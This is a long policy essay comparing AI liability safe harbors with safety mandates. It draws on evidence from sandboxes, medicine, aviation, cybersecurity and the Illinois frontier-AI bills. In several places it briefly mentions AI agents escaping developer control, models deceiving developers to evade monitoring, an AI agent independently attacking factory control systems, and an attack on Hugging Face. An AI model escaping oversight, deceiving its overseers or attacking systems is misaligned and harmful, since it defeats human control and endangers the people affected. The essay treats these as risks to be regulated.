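The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. In 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting groups of financial technology companies test products under supervision. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) estimates the sandbox's effect using differences in when companies entered. Companies that entered raised 15% more capital than those that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

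The study attributes the extra funding to lower regulatory costs and to investors learning more about the companies. A regulator's examination of a startup may reassure investors who know little about it. But the regulator chose the participants, so some of the extra funding may be due to its skill in picking promising companies.

None of these outcomes measures harm to customers. A lender could raise more money and survive longer while its customers took on loans they couldn't repay. The authority's 2017 review reported that about 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch. This shows that the sandbox helped products reach the market, but not whether customers were better off.

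Utah's separate sandbox for legal services, which the state's supreme court created in 2020, comes closer to testing safety because participants report complaints. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence of substantial harm to consumers there. Complaints are an imperfect measure, though, because clients without legal training may not notice bad advice.

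A better test for AI would compare the harm rate in the sandbox with the rate under ordinary rules. Utah could offer AI renewals to a random subset of eligible patients, then compare their hospital visits and missed doses with those of the rest. The agreement with Doctronic doesn't call for such a comparison. In its presentation to the medical board, the Office listed a clinical trial framework as one of four long-term models for regulating medical AI.

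Sandboxes also take up regulators' time. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank report on financial technology that confirmed the benefits of sandboxes but warned that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh them. Utah's Office told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate.

### When the regulator promotes the company

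A regulator that runs a sandbox has a stake in its success. It recruits companies, announces their arrival and cites their progress when it asks legislators to renew the program. A trial that goes badly calls the regulator's judgment into question, which may make it slow to act on warnings. The law can strengthen this incentive. The EU tells authorities to use their discretion over sandboxes "with the objective of supporting innovation", and Utah's Office counts fostering innovation among its three goals, alongside protecting the public.

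Critics of the Doctronic pilot had some grounds for this suspicion. The state announced it in a news release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that it had heard about the agreement only afterward, and called on the state to suspend the program immediately. Regulators refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the state does not promote or have a financial interest in any private company.

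The Office's later conduct gives its supporters a reasonable answer. It published the board's letter, set up a joint working group with the board, and made the first stage of the trial harder to complete. It also recruited one of the pilot's critics, the Stanford law and health policy professor Michelle Mello, to its advisory group. Mello had written that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, and that companies might expand an approved system with less scrutiny than it received at first. (The group also includes a partner in an investment firm.)

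Several safeguards are meant to separate supervision from promotion. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without the Office's written approval, and the law states that participation is not an endorsement. Outside evaluators will assess new proposals, although the Office approves those evaluators. In newer pilots that let an AI diagnose and treat simple conditions, a company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours. The report automatically pauses the AI's independent decisions, and physicians resume reviewing every case.

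Automatic rules like this address the objection more directly than a promise of neutrality. A regulator that has publicly praised a company may hesitate to pause its trial, but if the agreement automatically requires a pause, the regulator has no decision to make. The same applies to Legion's numerical thresholds. Under Doctronic's original agreement, by contrast, officials could see a 91% agreement rate and then decide whether it was good enough.

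## Evidence from medicine, aviation and cybersecurity

No AI safe harbor has been in effect long enough to show whether it reduces harm. Texas's defense is less than a year old, Colorado's never took effect, and California's framework has not started. The early results from Utah's prescription pilot come from a period when physicians were still checking the AI's renewals.

The closest evidence comes from other fields, and medicine has examples of three kinds of reform. Some laws tied protection from lawsuits to a safety practice, as the AI bills do. Others limited liability without requiring anything new, and some reforms raised safety standards without offering any protection.

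### Guideline defenses for doctors

In 1990, Maine passed a law that let doctors in four specialties use compliance with official practice guidelines as an affirmative defense to malpractice claims. Advisory committees selected 19 guidelines, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. One described when a crash victim needs neck X-rays. Emergency physicians tended to order them for nearly everyone because they feared lawsuits, even though a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs almost never has a neck fracture. Legislators hoped the defense would reduce this kind of "defensive medicine."

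*Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reported that 90% of the state's anesthesiologists, 93% of its emergency physicians, 96% of its obstetricians and more than 97% of eligible radiologists had enrolled in the program. Joining carried little legal risk, because a patient could not use a doctor's failure to follow a guideline as evidence unless the doctor raised the guideline first.

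The guidelines took effect in January 1992. The experiment eventually ran for eight years, and no doctor used the defense in court during that time. The guidelines covered few cases, perhaps 1% or 2% by one supporter's estimate. Defense lawyers also worried that a jury would think less of a doctor who seemed to be following a checklist, and they were reluctant to be the first to test the statute on appeal.

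The defense might still have changed how doctors practiced. Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to find out whether it had, but *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) concluded that the data were too poor to tell. The state's main malpractice insurer kept its claims in six incompatible computer systems, and doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently.

In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 closed Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and asked how each would have ended if the state had had a safe harbor based on guidelines. The result would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them.

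Ubel (2014), a physician who summarized the study, gives the underlying counts. Three claims would have switched to the doctor's side, and 14 would probably have gone against doctors who had not followed a guideline. In 41 cases, the patient would have escaped injury if the doctor had followed one. (Ubel puts the total at 970 claims, but three is about 1% of 266, so the counts probably refer to the smaller number.)

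The 14 losses presumably depend on patients being allowed to use a guideline against a doctor, which Maine's law mostly prevented. In this sample, the safe harbor could have prevented at most the 41 injuries, about 15% of the 266 claims. Some of those doctors would have ignored the guideline anyway, but the study can't show how many because none of them practiced under such a rule.

The sample also leaves out most injuries. The Oregon Medical Liability Task Force (2010) cites research from other states in which about 98% of patients injured by negligence never filed a claim. A safe harbor that improved care would help those patients too. But if so few victims sue, a doctor who worried only about paying damages would have little reason to want a safe harbor. Maine's doctors may have joined because lawsuits are also stressful and hurt their reputations.

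Nobody has run a better test since. A 2019 review, *Defensive Medicine*, found no medical safe harbor law in force that could settle the question. Italy tied health workers' criminal liability to guidelines in 2017, but *The Impact on Healthcare Workers of Italian Law n. 24/2017* relied on a survey of those workers, which can't show whether patients became safer.

The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, takes a milder approach that resembles California's rule on AI audits. According to *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2025), compliance with a suitable guideline may be enough to support a finding that a doctor took proper care, but it is not conclusive.

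### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio's cybersecurity law is the closest existing model for the AI statutes that refer to technical frameworks. Since November 2018, a business sued over a data breach has had an affirmative defense if it maintained and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The program has to suit the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of available tools. The defense covers tort claims that poor security caused the breach. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) warns that companies can still face contract claims and action by regulators.

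Other states have since passed their own versions, with different rewards.

| State | In force since | Protection | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | November 2018 | Defense to tort claims | Security program based on a recognized framework |
| Utah | May 2021 | Defense to claims over poor security and, in some cases, a poor response | Security program based on a recognized framework |
| Connecticut | October 2021 | No punitive damages | Security program based on a recognized framework |
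| Iowa | July 2023 | Defense to tort claims | Security program based on a recognized framework |
| Tennessee | May 2024 | No liability in class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Texas | September 2025 | No exemplary damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Security program based on a recognized framework |
| Nebraska | September 2025 | No liability in class actions | No gross negligence or willful misconduct |
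| Oklahoma | January 2026 | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under the state's breach law | "Reasonable safeguards" and notice of breaches |

Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies from class action liability without requiring them to follow a security framework or even have a written security program, as long as their carelessness is not extreme. An older and stricter Nevada law, in effect since 2010, blocks damages if a company meets the payment card industry's security standard or, if it doesn't take cards, encrypts the personal data it sends or moves. West Virginia's legislature passed a defense like Ohio's in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

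After eight years, there appears to be no published study of how many companies adopted a framework because of these laws, whether those companies had fewer breaches, or how often defendants have used the defense in court. The available evidence is mostly lawyers' opinion. In *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Dissent, 2021), a repost of a 2021 news report, lawyers said some companies might ignore the safe harbors to avoid the burden of complying.

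The laws are hard to study. A company doesn't have to register to use Ohio's defense, so there is no list of participants. It has to prove that it qualifies only if someone sues, and if the case settles, a court may never decide whether it did. A company with customers in many states is also unlikely to overhaul its security because of one state's law, so a comparison of Ohio with its neighbors might show little difference.

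Economists have made this kind of comparison for state laws that require companies to notify people about breaches, and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after the laws passed. These laws are mandates, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee results either, although they require companies to disclose breaches, not to improve security.

### Lower damages and higher standards

Medicine also allows a direct comparison between a liability shield and a standard. Nearly 30 American states have capped the damages that malpractice victims can win for pain and suffering, which partly shields doctors without requiring anything of them in return.

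About 14 states also changed the standard of care during the years studied in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016). Courts in those states had compared doctors with others in the same area, but began holding them to a national standard, without giving them any protection in exchange. This raised the legal standard in states where care was worse than average and arguably lowered it where care was better.

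In a 2014 working paper, Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to compare states that adopted each reform with states that did not, before and after the change. The table shows their estimates for four bad outcomes, so a negative number means that care improved.

| Outcome | After a damages cap | After the standard rose | After the standard fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
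| Hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Serious injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

The estimates for caps are all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the margins of error, caps would have made these outcomes only 5% to 7% more common. The improvements after a rise in the standard were much larger, ranging from 9% to 42% even after the researchers controlled for other differences between states.

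Frakes and Jena explain the contrast by noting that malpractice courts usually judge doctors by customary practice. The threat of a lawsuit then mostly encourages doctors to carry on as before, so reducing the threat changes little. A new standard requires them to practice differently. Doctors may also learn from the standard what better care looks like, in which case fear of lawsuits would explain only part of the improvement.

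The working paper found no sign that states with poor care were already catching up before their rules changed. The evidence on caps is more disputed. Frakes and Jena cite Currie and MacLeod, who found that preventable delivery complications rose after states adopted caps, and Zabinski and Black, who found more adverse events after Texas adopted one in 2003. Frakes and Jena advise caution about the Texas estimate because it comes from a single state. Doctors are generally insured against malpractice damages, which may be one reason caps did so little. A developer that pays its own damages could react more strongly to a cap.

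If developers do respond like doctors, what a safe harbor requires will matter more than how large a reward it offers. On this evidence, the RISE Act's "industry peers" standard for model cards looks weak, because it too is based on custom. However, the reform that improved medical care was compulsory, and doctors who met the new standard got no special immunity. The reform is therefore better evidence for writing a demanding standard into law than for rewarding companies that volunteer to meet one.

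### Shields for old airplanes and new vaccines

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended American manufacturers' liability for defects in small aircraft more than 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a manufacturer can still be liable if it knowingly concealed information from the Federal Aviation Administration, or if the accident injured someone who was not aboard. Otherwise it doesn't have to do anything to earn the protection.

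Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to estimate the law's effect on accidents. Crash victims could generally sue the maker of a 17-year-old airplane but not of a 19-year-old one. The end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners and pilots took fewer risks once they could no longer rely on compensation from the manufacturer. Most of the improvement came from modest changes in how much they flew and what kind of flying they did.

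This result may still be consistent with the worked example, in which a full shield can lead a developer to take less care. The manufacturers had built these airplanes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, which, as Tabarrok points out, makes it possible to isolate the effect on the people who used the aircraft. The study doesn't show what a manufacturer would do if it knew, while designing a new airplane, that nobody could ever sue over it. The law also didn't remove liability for everyone. AVweb reports that more of it fell on pilots, owners, mechanics and the makers of component parts, who then had more reason to be careful.

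The closest AI equivalent is an old model that people have downloaded to their own computers, since its developer can no longer change or withdraw those copies. Protecting that developer from liability might make the businesses that use the model more careful. It would help less if the likely victims were outsiders, such as a hospital that someone else's AI agent breaks into, because the hospital has no control over how the agent is used. The aviation result also provides little evidence about models that a developer runs on its own computers, where it can still improve the safeguards and watch for misuse.

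Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, examined a liability shield for products that companies were still making. In 1988, the federal vaccine injury program sharply reduced manufacturers' liability. They found that the program lowered prices without affecting vaccine safety. They argue that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required so much of manufacturers that the threat of lawsuits had raised prices but not investment in safety.

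In the worked example, suppose a regulator already requires the extra care, which costs $14 million, and enforces the rule well. A developer liable for all the harm it causes faces another $15 million in expected damages. A shield would save the developer that $15 million, but the developer could not reduce its care without breaking the rule.

Severe vaccine injuries are rare, so a small change in their number would be hard to detect. The bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that it depends on the FDA. Philipson and colleagues argue that reducing liability may leave society worse off if no such agency exists. American law does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to prove their models are safe before releasing them. AI systems that the FDA reviews as medical devices are closer to the vaccine case, but the RISE Act would offer the same immunity for those systems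 and for products that no agency examines, such as legal research software.

### A voluntary code without a legal reward

In the late 1980s, the American chemical industry had a poor reputation, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

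King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the program worked. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other companies, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly.

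Total emissions from the industry fell by almost half over the period, so members still became cleaner. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have put more pressure on companies outside it by drawing attention to them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The program could also have improved things the study did not measure, they note, such as worker safety.

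One of the paper's explanations is that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell good companies from bad ones. A company accused of causing environmental damage might also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, so Responsible Care may have offered a small, informal legal benefit even though no statute granted one.

NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave companies similar discretion. A state that rewarded companies for adopting such a framework, without checking the results, might attract the companies with the most problems to hide.

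King and Lenox contrast the program with one in the nuclear industry, which Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the industry's own inspection body. The inspection body twice shared its assessments of a plant with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programs may need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance. The studies of the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy also suggest that close oversight is valuable.

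Responsible Care later did better. The program was moving toward outside verification when the first study came out. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King describes newer research that found members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

### What carries over to AI

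Maine had a large body of medical research to draw on when it wrote its guidelines, but they still applied to few lawsuits. Defense lawyers had predicted this problem, since a guideline had to be broad enough for the profession to accept it but specific enough to fit the facts of a particular injury. Meeting both requirements will probably be harder for general-purpose AI, because developers change their models often and researchers have not agreed on which tests show that a model is safe. A narrow AI product with an established task, such as reading one type of scan, is a better candidate for a safe harbor.

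The incentives of lawyers and companies probably carry over to AI more easily. A developer's lawyers might also rather settle a case or argue it in the usual way than be the first to rely on a new statute, so high enrollment would not prove that an AI safe harbor was working, just as it did not in Maine. Commercial success, which is mostly what the studies of financial sandboxes measured, would not prove it either.

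AI differs most from these fields in how often harm occurs and how easily researchers can count it. Hospitals treat millions of patients, and the aviation study had years of accidents to analyze. Suppose two groups of companies used an AI product equally often, and only one group had a safe harbor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 13.6% drop in accidents, the size of the drop in the aviation study, researchers would need about 790 accidents in the unprotected group and 680 in the protected one, at the usual 5% significance level. Prescription errors or unfair hiring decisions could reach those numbers. Attacks by escaped AI agents have so far been too few and too varied for this comparison, and researchers have no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

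Reports of AI incidents also rarely include the number of trouble-free uses, which researchers need to calculate a rate. A legislature could require participating companies to report both incidents and trouble-free uses from the start, so that evaluators don't face the problem the GAO had in Maine. Utah's law on mental health chatbots already has one advantage over Ohio's cybersecurity law, because suppliers must file a safety policy with the state before they can use the defense. If the state shares those filings, researchers can identify the participating suppliers. To find out whether those suppliers' users are safer, researchers would also need records of harm from suppliers that did not participate.

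## Shield or mandate: the choice in Illinois and Washington

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered two bills that involved similar safety documents from AI developers but differed on liability. Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they published a safety plan and a report on each model. Senate Bill 315 requires developers to publish such documents, requires the largest ones to hire an outside auditor every year, and leaves victims' existing legal claims unchanged. SB 3444 stalled in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

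Both bills cover "frontier" models, which they define mainly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models had passed this threshold by July, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| | SB 3444 (stalled) | SB 315 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
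| Who is covered | Any frontier developer that wants the protection | All frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| What the developer does | Publishes a safety protocol, follows it before release, and publishes a report at release | Publishes a safety framework, follows it, reports on each new model, reports serious incidents, and hires an auditor every year |
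| Who checks | A court, if someone sues | An independent auditor and the attorney general |
| Who must prove compliance | Not stated | Not stated, but the attorney general would normally have to prove a violation |
| Penalty for falling short | Loss of the protection | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| What victims of a catastrophe can recover | Nothing from the developer, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | Whatever existing law allows |

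### A shield for publishing a plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) protected developers only from claims over "critical harms," in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

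This threshold would have had the strange effect of shielding developers from liability for larger harms but not smaller ones. Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, attacks the control systems of several factories, and a jury would find its developer careless but not reckless. If the attack caused $900 million of damage, the developer could owe all of it, but a developer with the required documents would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.2 billion. Dean Ball's optional threshold would instead withdraw protection for the largest harms.

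The condition was easy to meet. The safety protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would cause concern, and how it would reduce the risks, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of these. The protocol also had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it would use none. The developer could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information without explaining why.

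A developer had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this would have let a developer promise to monitor its model for weapons requests, stop monitoring a month after release, and keep the shield unless stopping was reckless.

A further clause treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's frontier-model law had taken effect in January. A developer already obeying it could probably have claimed the Illinois shield without doing anything new, and victims in Illinois would have lost their claims without any gain in safety.

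Some developers with a similar protocol could have qualified in more demanding ways, by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models or by signing an agreement to give a federal agency access to their frontier models for research and evaluation. The agency could then publish information about its evaluations of released models. SB 3444 made this government testing optional. Requiring it would have made the shield easier to defend, because testing could find dangers that a published plan would miss.

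Legal scholars objected mainly to how little the bill required. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. It would be very hard to prove that a developer intended a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

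The exception for recklessness addresses part of this criticism. A developer might well have lost the shield if its own tests showed that a model could help build a weapon and it released the model without safeguards. But a company is usually reckless only if it knows about a serious risk and disregards it. A developer that did less testing would know about fewer risks, so the exception might have discouraged the most thorough tests.

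### A mandate with modest fines

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects its model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and handles risks from models it uses only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

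The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements. It can see unredacted documents, must describe any material deviations, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the worry that a certifier will be lenient to keep a client applies here too, even though the payment can't depend on the findings.

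SB 315 requires developers to cover certain subjects in their frameworks but sets no maximum level of risk, so companies with cautious and permissive frameworks can both pass their audits. As with Utah's mental health chatbots, companies can comply more easily if they make vague promises rather than precise ones.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier worked example, a developer facing weak liability took standard care only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $4 million. SB 315's maximum for a single repeat violation is $3 million, so the expected penalty would fall short even if the attorney general caught every violation. A company might publish a document or hire an auditor to avoid a fine like that, but it probably wouldn't delay a profitable product. The law relies on publicity and lawsuits for stronger incentives.

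Under Section 30 of SB 315, the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so a victim can't sue a developer just for breaking it. But the owner of a damaged factory could still sue for negligence, and might use a published audit report to show that the developer had ignored its own rules.

The law does offer developers some protection for being candid. Incident reports and any unredacted audit reports the state holds are exempt from public records requests. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Victims keep any claims they had before, although they may find out less.

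A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and a model's escape from its developer's control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold and might not have met this definition either.

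### How the companies lined up

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April. Munis reports that a company spokesperson told WIRED the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

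Anthropic backed a different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. It became the basis for SB 315, according to a passage from the newsletter Transformer reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). The passage also quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI, who called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time."

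In May, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national standards, had said nothing about the safe harbor, and had not meant to endorse it. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called its blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

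That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill made publishing a protocol and a report a condition of the shield but did not otherwise require it, so without the shield the bill would have had almost no effect. OpenAI may have misjudged the bill or changed its position after the public criticism, but the published statements don't show which.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Several technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that they called compulsory audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. It considers this argument weak. SB 315 partly addresses the objection by delaying audits until January 1, 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

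The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline four times before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. A third option, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), set out rules for product liability lawsuits against AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

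### The California and New York laws

SB 315 follows a template that two other states already adopted. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and later amended it to match California's law more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share the same core definitions, thresholds and structure. All require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. In each state only the attorney general can enforce these requirements, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

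The annual audit is Illinois's main addition. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the original RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU center.

California had tried to use liability more directly in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Investors and trade groups said its liability provisions would stifle small technology companies. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that the sponsors had dropped the liability provision from the new bill, and that some companies were still lobbying against the rest of it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't make it much easier or harder for an injured person to win damages, except by making more evidence public.

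OpenAI has since promoted this template. The July statement *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists its essential elements as published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned states against adding much more and asked for a similar national standard. Large developers may find such rules easier to bear than smaller rivals do. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that OpenAI's position on SB 53 might create an obstacle for competitors as well as help prevent a catastrophe.

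### What the outcome can say about safety

The vote in Illinois is good evidence about which approach has political support. A shield that required little more than publication lost its best-known corporate backer within about a month, while a mandate with audits passed the legislature almost unopposed. Two leading developers endorsed the mandate even though it offered no protection from lawsuits, which weakens the claim that such companies will cooperate only in return for that protection.

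This is weaker evidence about shields in general. SB 3444 required very little, and legislators might have treated a shield tied to government testing or a strict audit differently. SB 315 also benefited from copying two laws that the largest developers were already following or preparing to follow, so endorsing it may have added little to their obligations.

Nobody can yet say whether SB 315 makes AI safer, because its framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028. Measuring its effect will be hard even then. Crowell & Moring notes that the law's text applies to any frontier developer whose models are available to users in Illinois, which covers nearly every major developer in the world, so researchers will have no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison. They could count the deviations that auditors find and check whether companies correct them, but catastrophes will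 hopefully remain too rare to use in measuring the law's effect.

### The dispute over exemptions in Washington

The federal debate in September 2026 involved two kinds of legal protection, which some participants confused. One was a liability shield like the one in SB 3444. The other was an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," urging the leading companies to slow AI development together. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted them to set safety standards jointly and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The waiver would have protected companies from antitrust claims over those talks, but it would not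 have reduced Anthropic's liability to anyone its model injured.

Lawfare explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harm to competition, but condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification. Those can include agreements to limit output. A detailed pact among AI companies about when they will and won't release products might look like an agreement to limit output, even if its purpose is safety.

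Not everyone agreed that companies needed an exemption. Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not think a waiver was necessary. Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, for instance, already provides some antitrust protection for sharing information about a cyberattack. Agreeing to a pause is riskier than sharing information, which may be why the companies and their lawyers reached different conclusions.

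Other requests seem to have gone further than Amodei's. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is whatever keeps competitors out). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to attach an exemption to defense legislation.

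Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was to ensure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." In a television interview a week later, he imagined AI companies warning of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to take away their liability. He called that arrangement "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

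This is a reasonable objection to a liability shield, and it fits the economic case for making companies pay for the harm they cause. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's published request, which concerned antitrust law. Lehane also did not ask for a federal liability shield in his July statement, although he did say that policy should shift toward preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward." OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444 gave Bessent more reason to be suspicious.

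Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the antitrust request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The concern is that a few leading companies could use safety talks to delay one another's products, keep prices high or agree on standards that new competitors can't afford to meet. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argued more broadly in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the industry's proposals would all free it from ordinary law.

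Bessent also said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to." Any one of them can, but it may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Amodei's proposal was meant to solve this problem. A mandate could solve it too, by imposing the same limit on every developer without letting them negotiate it among themselves. Ferguson could therefore support such a rule despite his suspicion of the waiver, but Congress would have to pass it, and Amodei argued for a waiver partly because legislation moves slowly.

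### The best case for a shield

A shield can reach companies that a mandate leaves out. Consider a startup with $200 million in revenue that spends $150 million on computing power to train a frontier model. SB 315 requires it to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. SB 3444 would have offered this startup the same protection as OpenAI in return for a full safety protocol. The offer might have appealed to investors who feared losing everything in one lawsuit. (A company with few assets has less to lose from a billion-dollar claim, however, so some startups would have ignored it.)

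A shield can also spare developers from guessing what a jury will consider reasonable, but SB 3444 would have left some important questions open. Plaintiffs could still have argued that a developer was reckless, and the bill did not say which side had the burden of proof. The whole Act would also have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A developer that released a model while relying on the shield might therefore have lost it before an accident happened, and the bill had no transitional rule.

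### The best case for a mandate

Under a mandate, a developer still has a reason to do more than the law requires. Suppose two companies publish equally good safety plans, but one spends another $20 million on security measures that its plan doesn't mention. After a catastrophe covered by SB 3444, neither would owe anything unless it had been reckless. Under SB 315, the extra security could help the more careful company defeat a negligence claim, as well as making the catastrophe less likely.

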